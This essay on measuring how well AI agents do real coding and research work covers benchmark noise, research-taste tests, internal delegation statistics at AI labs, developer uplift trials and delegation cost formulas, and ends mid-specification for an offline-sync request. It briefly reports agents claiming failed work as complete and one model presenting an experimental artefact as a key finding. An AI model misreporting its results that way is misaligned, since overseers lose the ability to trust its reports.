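Ten tasks are too few to rank the leading models. If all 80 of Fable 5.1's runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. But repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way. If they always did, the 80 runs would count as only ten observations, and the margin would be about 30 points. The real margin lies between the two, and a different ten tasks could easily change the ranking.

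Real-SWE also relies on a verifier, so no engineer at these companies decided whether to keep the code. A run that gets every invoice right counts as a success even if the agent wrote the tax calculation twice.

### Whether one round of review would be enough

Many of these faults look easy to fix. A single comment would probably have been enough to correct the LOG_WARNING patch. In its 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. METR also thinks better instructions could prevent many of the quality problems that maintainers found in 2026.

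Another result from the 2026 study suggests that the faults were not all minor. METR recalculated the scores with a lower standard, accepting any patch that the maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. If most rejections had been over small details, the lower standard should have closed much of the gap.

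Neither study let the agents revise their work, so nobody knows how many of the rejected patches would have been accepted after one round of comments. Detailed test reports helped a lot on DeepSWE, so a maintainer's specific comments probably would too, but someone would still have to read the patch closely enough to write them.

Tidy code may also matter less if agents do most of the maintenance. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, because good documentation and tests help any project as it grows. Cuadron and Gupta's later experiment gives the idea some support, since agents built on their own correct code almost as well as on the original developers' code, at least over 20 small requests. The developer of the note-taking app may need to read the sync code only if a user loses a note and the agent cannot find out why.

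## Research tasks and the judgement they need

Before the work starts, the developer of the note-taking app can list what offline sync must do. They may also want the app's search to find the right note more often. An agent could change how the app ranks results, correct users' spelling or train a small model on past searches, but nobody knows in advance which will help. The agent has to choose what to try, interpret the result and decide what to do next. Researchers call skill at making these choices "research taste".

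The results are also noisy, so training the same model twice from different random starting values will produce slightly different scores. Suppose this random error has a standard deviation of one point, and an agent tries 20 changes that make no real difference. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above the true value by luck. An agent that reports this as an improvement is wrong, even though all its code worked. To discover the mistake, it would have to repeat the experiment or check the change on fresh data.

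In earlier tests, an agent had to do the whole job. METR's RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, and MLE-bench uses competitions from the website Kaggle, so scores on both depend on the agent's ideas as well as its code. In PaperBench, agents reproduce published AI papers, so they start with someone else's main idea.

### Choosing experiments for another agent to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher cannot gain an advantage by programming better. A monitor checks each description before the Coder sees it, to keep the Coder from making the research decisions.

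TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published a similar task as an example. In that example, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages, which all count equally. But the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

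In the published exchange, the Researcher first asks for an equal share of each language, with no filtering. The Coder has to repeat the Zulu text almost five times to reach an equal share. The Researcher could next test whether that repetition does harm, or whether removing spam and cookie notices helps more. Each experiment uses some of the 40 hours of chip time allowed, and the whole run can last at most 120 hours. The Researcher sees each submission's score on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set that it never sees.

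Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

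### What "2.3 times as efficient" means

TasteVal's main measure is how much chip time a model saves compared with the best expert attempt:

**compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours, to reach the same score**

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If the model took 20 hours to reach the score the expert ended with after 40, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the expert took 10 hours to pass the score the model ended with after 40, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. They ran most models six times per task and took the geometric mean of the multipliers, so that 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

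This method doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and used Opus 5's multiplier against the experts to convert the results. The table shows four of the 20 models they tested.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
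| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (seven tasks) | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused one task. With so few tasks, the intervals are wide, and only Opus 5.5's lies entirely above the experts' level of 1. The comparison favours the experts in one respect, because it sets a model's typical run against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

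The best models' multipliers doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The recent rate is close to that of METR's time horizons. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, because the choice of tasks causes most of the uncertainty and affects all models similarly.

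The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each run on a scale where a weak starting solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1, regardless of how much chip time the run needed. These scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The two trends can differ this much because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model always scores 0.1 higher. The model reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2. But after 40 hours it reaches 1.1, only 10% above the expert's score. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore measures speed, and its solutions were not necessarily 2.3 times as good.

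Models have become better at using the whole budget. GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of chip time in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

Even so, the experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest ones began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

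Neither the models nor the experts produced anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5 to compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Some modified a known method, but none had a component absent from the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. The tasks may have been too short or too well suited to known methods for anyone to need a new one.

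### Taking the score away

Most real research has no program that scores each attempt. To see how much the models depended on one, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of the tasks. They still told the Researcher that someone would score its work, but they didn't tell it how, and they gave it no scores during the run.

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
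| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by at least half. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the score and would probably have done worse without it too.

Almost every run responded by building its own test data. Opus 5 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and collected similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. A stronger model can apparently replace some of the missing feedback if it understands the goal well enough to measure progress towards it.

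An agent with good enough judgement could also skip many experiments by predicting how they would turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from their own runs, giving models the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. The simplest prediction is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030. For now, they have to run many experiments to find out what works.

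### Work that only people can judge

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

A good test has to measure something worth knowing, separate strong models from weak ones and leave no room for shortcuts. Designing such a test is difficult for people too, as the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified show. The designer may learn about a flaw only months later, after many models have attempted the test.

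Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless a design could clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. The ratings suggest that the models are improving but are too coarse to show how fast.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can't run an experiment to find out how good an argument is, so it has to use judgement. Before Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on a set of rated conceptual arguments, which is probably the same task or a similar one.

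METR (2026) had also seen weak judgement in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. In June, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Epoch AI gives models tasks its employees regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. The score is the share of requirements the work meets, and Epoch AI could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%.

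*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that shows why research results need interpretation. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was accurate, and nothing in the data showed that the conclusion was wrong. To catch the error, a human researcher would need to question the experiment's design and look at some of the empty answers.

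The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to learn from when it designed a graphic, but its chart was too crowded to get the point across. An Epoch AI designer made a simple, clear chart for the same task.

An average of 65% could still leave a person with more than 35% of the work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the models may meet the easier requirements first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents carrying out whole research projects, from the initial idea to a working program and a report on the results. The best agent often completed 60% to 70% of the steps but got only 3% of the projects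 entirely right.

Epoch AI's November round included newer models, but the result was the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general ability.

### Fast feedback and slow feedback

Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts on TasteVal within weeks of Epoch AI's finding that no model could replace its staff. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how quickly an agent learns whether an idea was good. TasteVal's scoring program usually takes less than ten minutes. On Epoch AI's tasks, a person has to read the finished work, and in much other research it may take months to find out.

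Fast feedback lets an agent make up for mediocre ideas by trying many of them. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of helping. If an agent can try 20 and a reliable score shows which ones worked, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one good idea (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it has to submit one idea without testing any, its chance is 10%. Better judgement raises the odds in both cases, but an agent that can't test its ideas depends on it entirely.

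*The Tasteful Agent (2026)* tests this kind of choice more directly, by asking models which of two options is better at decision points in long research and engineering projects. Each question is asked with the options in both orders, and the model must choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7%. The models have some judgement, but even the best one failed on about two out of five decisions.

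Feedback also affects what models learn in training, and in code and mathematics a program can score every run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures that mostly cover those fields, but says it may not have sped up as much in areas without automatic checking.

Expert opinion is a much weaker training signal. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety studies, and looked for pairs on which experienced researchers agreed. Even so, it estimates that a researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. A model trained on one expert's preferences would often learn choices that another expert would reject.

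The standards differ too, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A model can beat TasteVal's experts by reaching their score sooner, even if its solution has obvious weaknesses, whereas Epoch AI rejects work that misses even one requirement. TasteVal also supplies the research question and the measure of success, while a model that designs a test for METR has to come up with much of that itself.

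Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment without scores is the best evidence on how much feedback matters, because the tasks and models stayed the same. Opus 5 lost about half its efficiency but could still do useful research. If the result holds for other tasks, missing feedback explains only part of the poor results at METR and Epoch AI, and the rest comes from the stricter standards and wider range of skills those tasks require.

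### How to tell whether the gap is closing

TasteVal's tasks have fast feedback by design, so higher scores on it would not show whether models are progressing as quickly on work without such feedback. A better measure is how quickly successive models improve when they cannot see the score. Without the score, Opus 5 kept 49% of its efficiency and Opus 4.5 kept 40%, so the newer and older models lost similar shares. This gives no sign that progress is slower without a score, but two models and four tasks are too few to rule it out. A larger study would also need experts to work without the score, to show whether models lose more efficiency than people do.

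The most convincing change on METR's design task would be its staff starting to use tests designed by models. Until then, METR could mix the models' designs with human ones and have its researchers rate them without knowing which are which. Blind rating would also show how often people's designs fall short, and repeating it each year with the same standard would produce a trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

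A simpler sign is whether Epoch AI stops doing one of its tasks by hand. This has happened once, with basic charts. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. It expects to hand over more tasks as models improve. But making a chart is among the most clearly defined parts of a researcher's job. It would mean much more if Epoch AI let a model choose the next experiment and the results, months later, showed that the model had chosen well.

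## What happens when agents are given real work

Epoch AI tries out new models on about a dozen of its own tasks. OpenAI's researchers give agents real work all day, and the company estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In METR's latest tests, the best models reportedly succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about a working week.

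That is nearly 20 times as long, but both figures may be accurate because OpenAI and METR include different tasks, count different people's hours and define success differently.

### How OpenAI scores the work its researchers hand over

OpenAI published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration* in 2026, the first on 6 September and the second on 18 November. The September report draws on sessions in which members of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, used coding agents for their normal work.

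OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI agent judged whether each had succeeded. It counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the real outcome. This safeguard matters because agents often report failed work as complete. But leaving out the unclear cases may overstate the agents' success rate. It is harder to tell whether a research plan was any good than whether a crashed program runs again, and Epoch AI found that models do worse on open-ended work like research planning.

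The estimates of human time are another weak point, since nobody timed a person on these tasks. Even experts' estimates can be off by a factor of four. OpenAI's bands, such as two to four hours, are only a factor of two wide, so many tasks are probably in the wrong band.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of that period, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so the definition allows for interventions.

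The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Counting only unassisted successes is a stricter standard than most users need. If half of the successes in the longer band still involved some help in October, agents and researchers together would have completed about 70% of those tasks (35% ÷ 0.5). This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

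Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counts the other 75% of these coding tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

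A model's serving code is ordinary software that a program can test, so the 25% is a reason not to assume that agents do well wherever tests exist. Agents may find this code hard because it has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. The tasks may also be longer than ones like looking over a training run, which can take a few minutes.

### Better agents or better-chosen requests

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to keep difficult tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even without better agents.

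A change in the mix of tasks could raise the success rate substantially even if the agents don't improve. Suppose their success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks involving serving code. A researcher who delegates only serving code will see a success rate of 25%. If 39% of the requests are for monitoring instead, the rate rises to 46%, almost exactly the increase that OpenAI reports.

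OpenAI's September data show a shift in this direction. The amount of text agents produced rose for every kind of research activity between January and August, with monitoring among the areas with a notable increase. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same band.

Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reports more delegation of higher-level and longer tasks, and its customers have done the same. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied Codex use in the first half of 2026 and found that the share of individual users who asked for at least one task estimated at more than eight hours of expert work grew nearly tenfold.

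Some of the improvement is almost certainly real, because newer models also did much better on fixed tests over the same months. To find out how much, OpenAI could save a sample of requests from March, along with the files as they were then, and give them to each new model. The researchers' later choices would then not affect the comparison.

### Minutes at the office, hours on the benchmark

Naam argues that internal data of this kind discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that forecasters have mistaken progress on those tasks for progress on real work. Naam cites OpenAI's November report and comparable data in the model card that Google released with Gemini 4 Argon.

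Naam estimates the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time, and compares it with the length expected from METR's chart. METR had not measured all these models in the same way, so Naam worked out the expected length from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Expected task length based on | Multiple of OpenAI's internal length | Multiple of Google's internal length |
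|---|---|---|
| Index scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast | 111 | 114 |
| Index scores of the leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The leading models' expected length was 26.7 hours. Dividing by 133 and 177 gives internal lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The two companies collected their data separately, so the similar results make it less likely that OpenAI's result comes from a peculiarity of its method.

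OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula for the time horizon needs only two points to fix the curve. If every task is placed in the middle of its band, on a scale of doublings, the two bands are centred on 2.8 and 5.7 hours, with these results:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
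| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but it lies far outside the range of the data, so small errors change it a lot. If the success rate in the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be just under ten. The 50% horizon would change by only about seven minutes either way.

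Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply, and the table shows similarly slow growth from March. But the 50% horizon, which is better supported, grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's recent measurements. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because changes in what researchers delegated also affect OpenAI's.

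Naam's essay lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the capabilities index may be a poor basis for the comparison. Converting the index into hours adds uncertainty, but the gap remains without that conversion. If METR's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that horizon is 18 times as long as the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data, roughly half the ratio Naam finds for matching models.

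Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do. This could explain why the multiple is 133 for the leading models and 33 for matching ones, but it can't explain the remaining 33. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can check whether its staff get better results.

Critics also point out that a researcher may ask for something no agent could do, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file or because the idea doesn't work. A benchmark's designers try to remove such tasks. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, which is a generous allowance, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the possible tasks in the shorter band (46% ÷ 0.8) and 44% in the longer one. Their 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 44 minutes instead of 16, which is less than three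 times as long.

A larger part of the gap may come from whose hours are counted. METR's hours are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, its implied 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer, and the upper end matches METR's working week.

Interventions also lower OpenAI's figures. In a METR test, the agent continues until it finishes or runs out of budget. A researcher at OpenAI can interrupt after ten minutes because the agent is slow or the plan has changed, and the task then doesn't count as completed without help, even if the agent would have succeeded.

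These differences could account for most of the gap, although no one has measured them on the same tasks. Real work is probably also harder for agents. Kinniment and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, as many of OpenAI's tasks probably do. Naam has good reason to warn that a horizon of a week does not mean a company can safely hand over a week's work. The argument that METR has mismeasured progress on its own kind of task is much weaker.

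The internal figures are more useful to someone who knows their own code, such as the developer of the note-taking app. At OpenAI, agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

### Timing people who use agents

An agent that finishes half its tasks may still save a lot of time, or it may waste time on the other half. The most direct way to find out is to time people. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly selected which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The models dated from early 2025, so the result is now of historical interest.

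METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains why the method had stopped giving reliable answers by February. The new data suggested a material speed-up, but some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Others took part but withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Keeping tasks out of a trial can greatly reduce the speed-up it measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and an agent would cut five to 15 minutes and the other five to 55 minutes. All ten would then take 5 hours 50 minutes instead of ten hours, a speed-up of 1.7 times. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, METR sees only the tasks that fell from 60 minutes to 55, a speed-up of 1.09 times.

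Timing each task separately can also give the wrong result when a developer runs several agents at once. Three tasks might take 90 minutes each by hand, or 4.5 hours in total. With three agents working side by side, each task might take two hours, but the developer would finish all three in those same two hours. A trial that timed each task separately would record that AI had made the developer slower, because each task took 30 minutes longer than it would have by hand.

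METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried a different design. It gave all participants the same task, so they could not choose what to include, and it gave them all an AI model, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data). Participants had eight hours of active working time, which excluded periods when the agent worked and they did something else.

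People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI. Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, it measures speed, not the quality of the final result.

The pilot used a single task that suited agents. A program can measure a script's running time after every change, and making code faster was the kind of work agents did best in Multi-step SWE. The speed-up could easily be smaller for a job like offline sync, where much of the time is spent deciding what the app should do. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

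### Progress across a whole laboratory

METR has also tried to estimate the combined effect of AI on Anthropic's progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

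METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

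Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, growth was only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can still argue for a steady rate with a single jump by looking only at released models. The faster growth is clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

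METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that develops models without AI, and it thinks other factors influenced the faster progress in late 2025.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would probably still disagree if they could see it.

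Anthropic publishes a separate measure of how much of its research its models carry out. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so the 26% is a share of all research work, including work that nobody delegated, while OpenAI's 46% covers only delegated tasks. Anthropic's measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

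### Why a project speeds up less than its tasks

Someone has to check what an agent produces and redo it if it is wrong. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, a check takes half an hour and always finds a failure, and a failed attempt is worthless. The average time for a delegated task is then:

**time = 0.5 hours + chance of failure × 3 hours**

At March's success rate of 23%, this comes to 2.8 hours, so delegation saves about 11 minutes. At October's rate of 46%, twice as high, it comes to 2.1 hours, only a quarter less. At 79%, the rate for monitoring, it comes to 1.1 hours. These assumptions are pessimistic because a researcher can often rescue a failed attempt with a short instruction, but a fault that the check misses can later waste far more than three hours.

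Most projects also include work that agents speed up less. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled this for AI research. Let β be the share of time that people spent on coding before they had AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds up coding. A researcher's overall speed-up, U, is then:

**U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))**

σ describes how easily extra code can make up for other work, such as choosing experiments. If σ is 0, every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. With higher values, a researcher can write more code and do less other work, for instance by trying ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. When σ is 1, the formula becomes U = g^β. The table assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

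| Value of σ | Speed-up if coding is 4 times as fast | Speed-up if coding is 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

In the first row, even instant coding could not raise the speed-up above 2. Nobody knows which value of σ is right for AI research, and Kwa tested a range. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's analysis reported being able to test product ideas faster with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

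OpenAI's figures for agent activity are much larger than its apparent gains from using agents. In October, agents ran each day for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Longer runs can raise both figures, and higher model prices can raise the second, even if the researchers get no more done.

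In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Taken literally, this answer implies that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, or 1.7 times as much per person. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the effect of adding 5.7 colleagues. Respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, so their answers give only a rough idea of what the agents are worth to them.

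The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and experiments will still need chips. Writing experiments faster helps little if a team doesn't have enough chips to run them.

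Faster output also leaves more to check. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others.

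## What the user does when the agent does the work

When an agent writes the code, the person who asked for it still has to decide what to build, what the agent may change and whether the result is good enough to use. Programmers used to make many of these decisions while writing the code. For example, a developer who adds offline sync by hand has to decide how to handle conflicting edits when they reach that part of the code. With an agent, the developer has to anticipate the question or find out afterwards how the agent handled it.

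Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who decides what in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified every meaningful decision in each session as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan, such as which files to change. The study leaves out runs without a user present, where the agent's share of decisions is probably larger.

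The split looks similar at OpenAI. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the text its researchers' agents produced up to August 2026, and OpenAI wrote in September that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with a sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the agents' part in planning may be growing.

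It is harder to tell whether those researchers now spend their hours writing code or checking it, because OpenAI tallies their contributions by research area. By that tally, EconoTimes reports, work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who changed fields and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

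### Choosing what to hand over

A programmer used to decide which job to do next. Now they also have to decide whether an agent should do it, and the length of the job is only part of the answer. The average amount of the person's own time that a delegated job takes is:

**time with an agent = w + r + (1 − p) × f**

Here w is the time to write the request, r the time to review the result, p the chance that the agent succeeds and f the time to repair a failed attempt. The agent's running time doesn't count if the person can do something else meanwhile. The table applies the formula to four invented jobs, using OpenAI's October success rate of 46% for the three-hour ones.

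| Job | By hand | Request | Review | Repair | Success rate | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, easy to repair | 180 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 46% | 77 min |
| Easy to check, but a failure means starting again | 180 min | 15 min | 30 min | 180 min | 46% | 142 min |
| Hard to check, and a failure means starting again | 180 min | 15 min | 90 min | 180 min | 46% | 202 min |
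| Small fix | 20 min | 5 min | 12 min | 20 min | 80% | 21 min |

Delegation loses time in the last two rows. In the third, an extra hour of review turns a saving of 38 minutes into a loss of 22. In the fourth, the agent usually succeeds, but explaining the job and checking the result takes almost as long as doing it. If H is the time the job takes by hand, delegation saves time only when:

**p > 1 − (H − w − r) ÷ f**

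The agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time in the second row and more than 58% in the third. In the first row, any success rate is enough, because even a failed attempt leaves the person with less than three hours of work.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure later takes 20 hours to fix, perhaps because users lose notes and the developer has to restore them from backups. This adds about an hour to the average time for a three-hour job, so delegation now loses time in the second row too.

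People choose the wrong jobs at this stage if they consider how tedious a job is to do but not how hard it is to check. A new colour scheme for the note-taking app might take days by hand, but the developer can check it by looking at each screen. Offline sync is much harder to check, because its faults appear only when two devices change the same data in a particular order. Automatic checks for those cases make the job more suitable for an agent, since the developer can rerun them after every attempt.

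### Rewriting "add offline sync to this app"

A programmer working alone could keep most of the specification in their head. An agent has only what is in its prompt and the files, so the developer has to write down anything it could not work out from those. The original request might become:

```
GOAL
People can read, write and edit notes without a connection.
Changes reach their other devices within a minute of
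reconnecting.

NOT PART OF THIS JOB
Shared notebooks, attachments, changes to the login code.

CONSTRAINTS
- Never discard text that a user typed. If someone edits a note
  on two devices, keep both versions and label the second one
  "conflicting copy".
- Do not use a phone's clock to decide which edit is newer.
- Add no outside libraries without asking.

A user who asks an agent to add offline syncing to a notes app can define when the work is done by listing five conditions. First, when two copies of the app go offline, edit the same note and reconnect, both texts are on both devices. Second, if one copy deletes a note while the other edits it, the edited text survives. Third, if the app crashes while sending 50 changes, each change has arrived exactly once after a restart. Fourth, the sample database from the current version opens with every note intact. Fifth, all existing tests pass,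 and none of them has changed.

ASK FIRST
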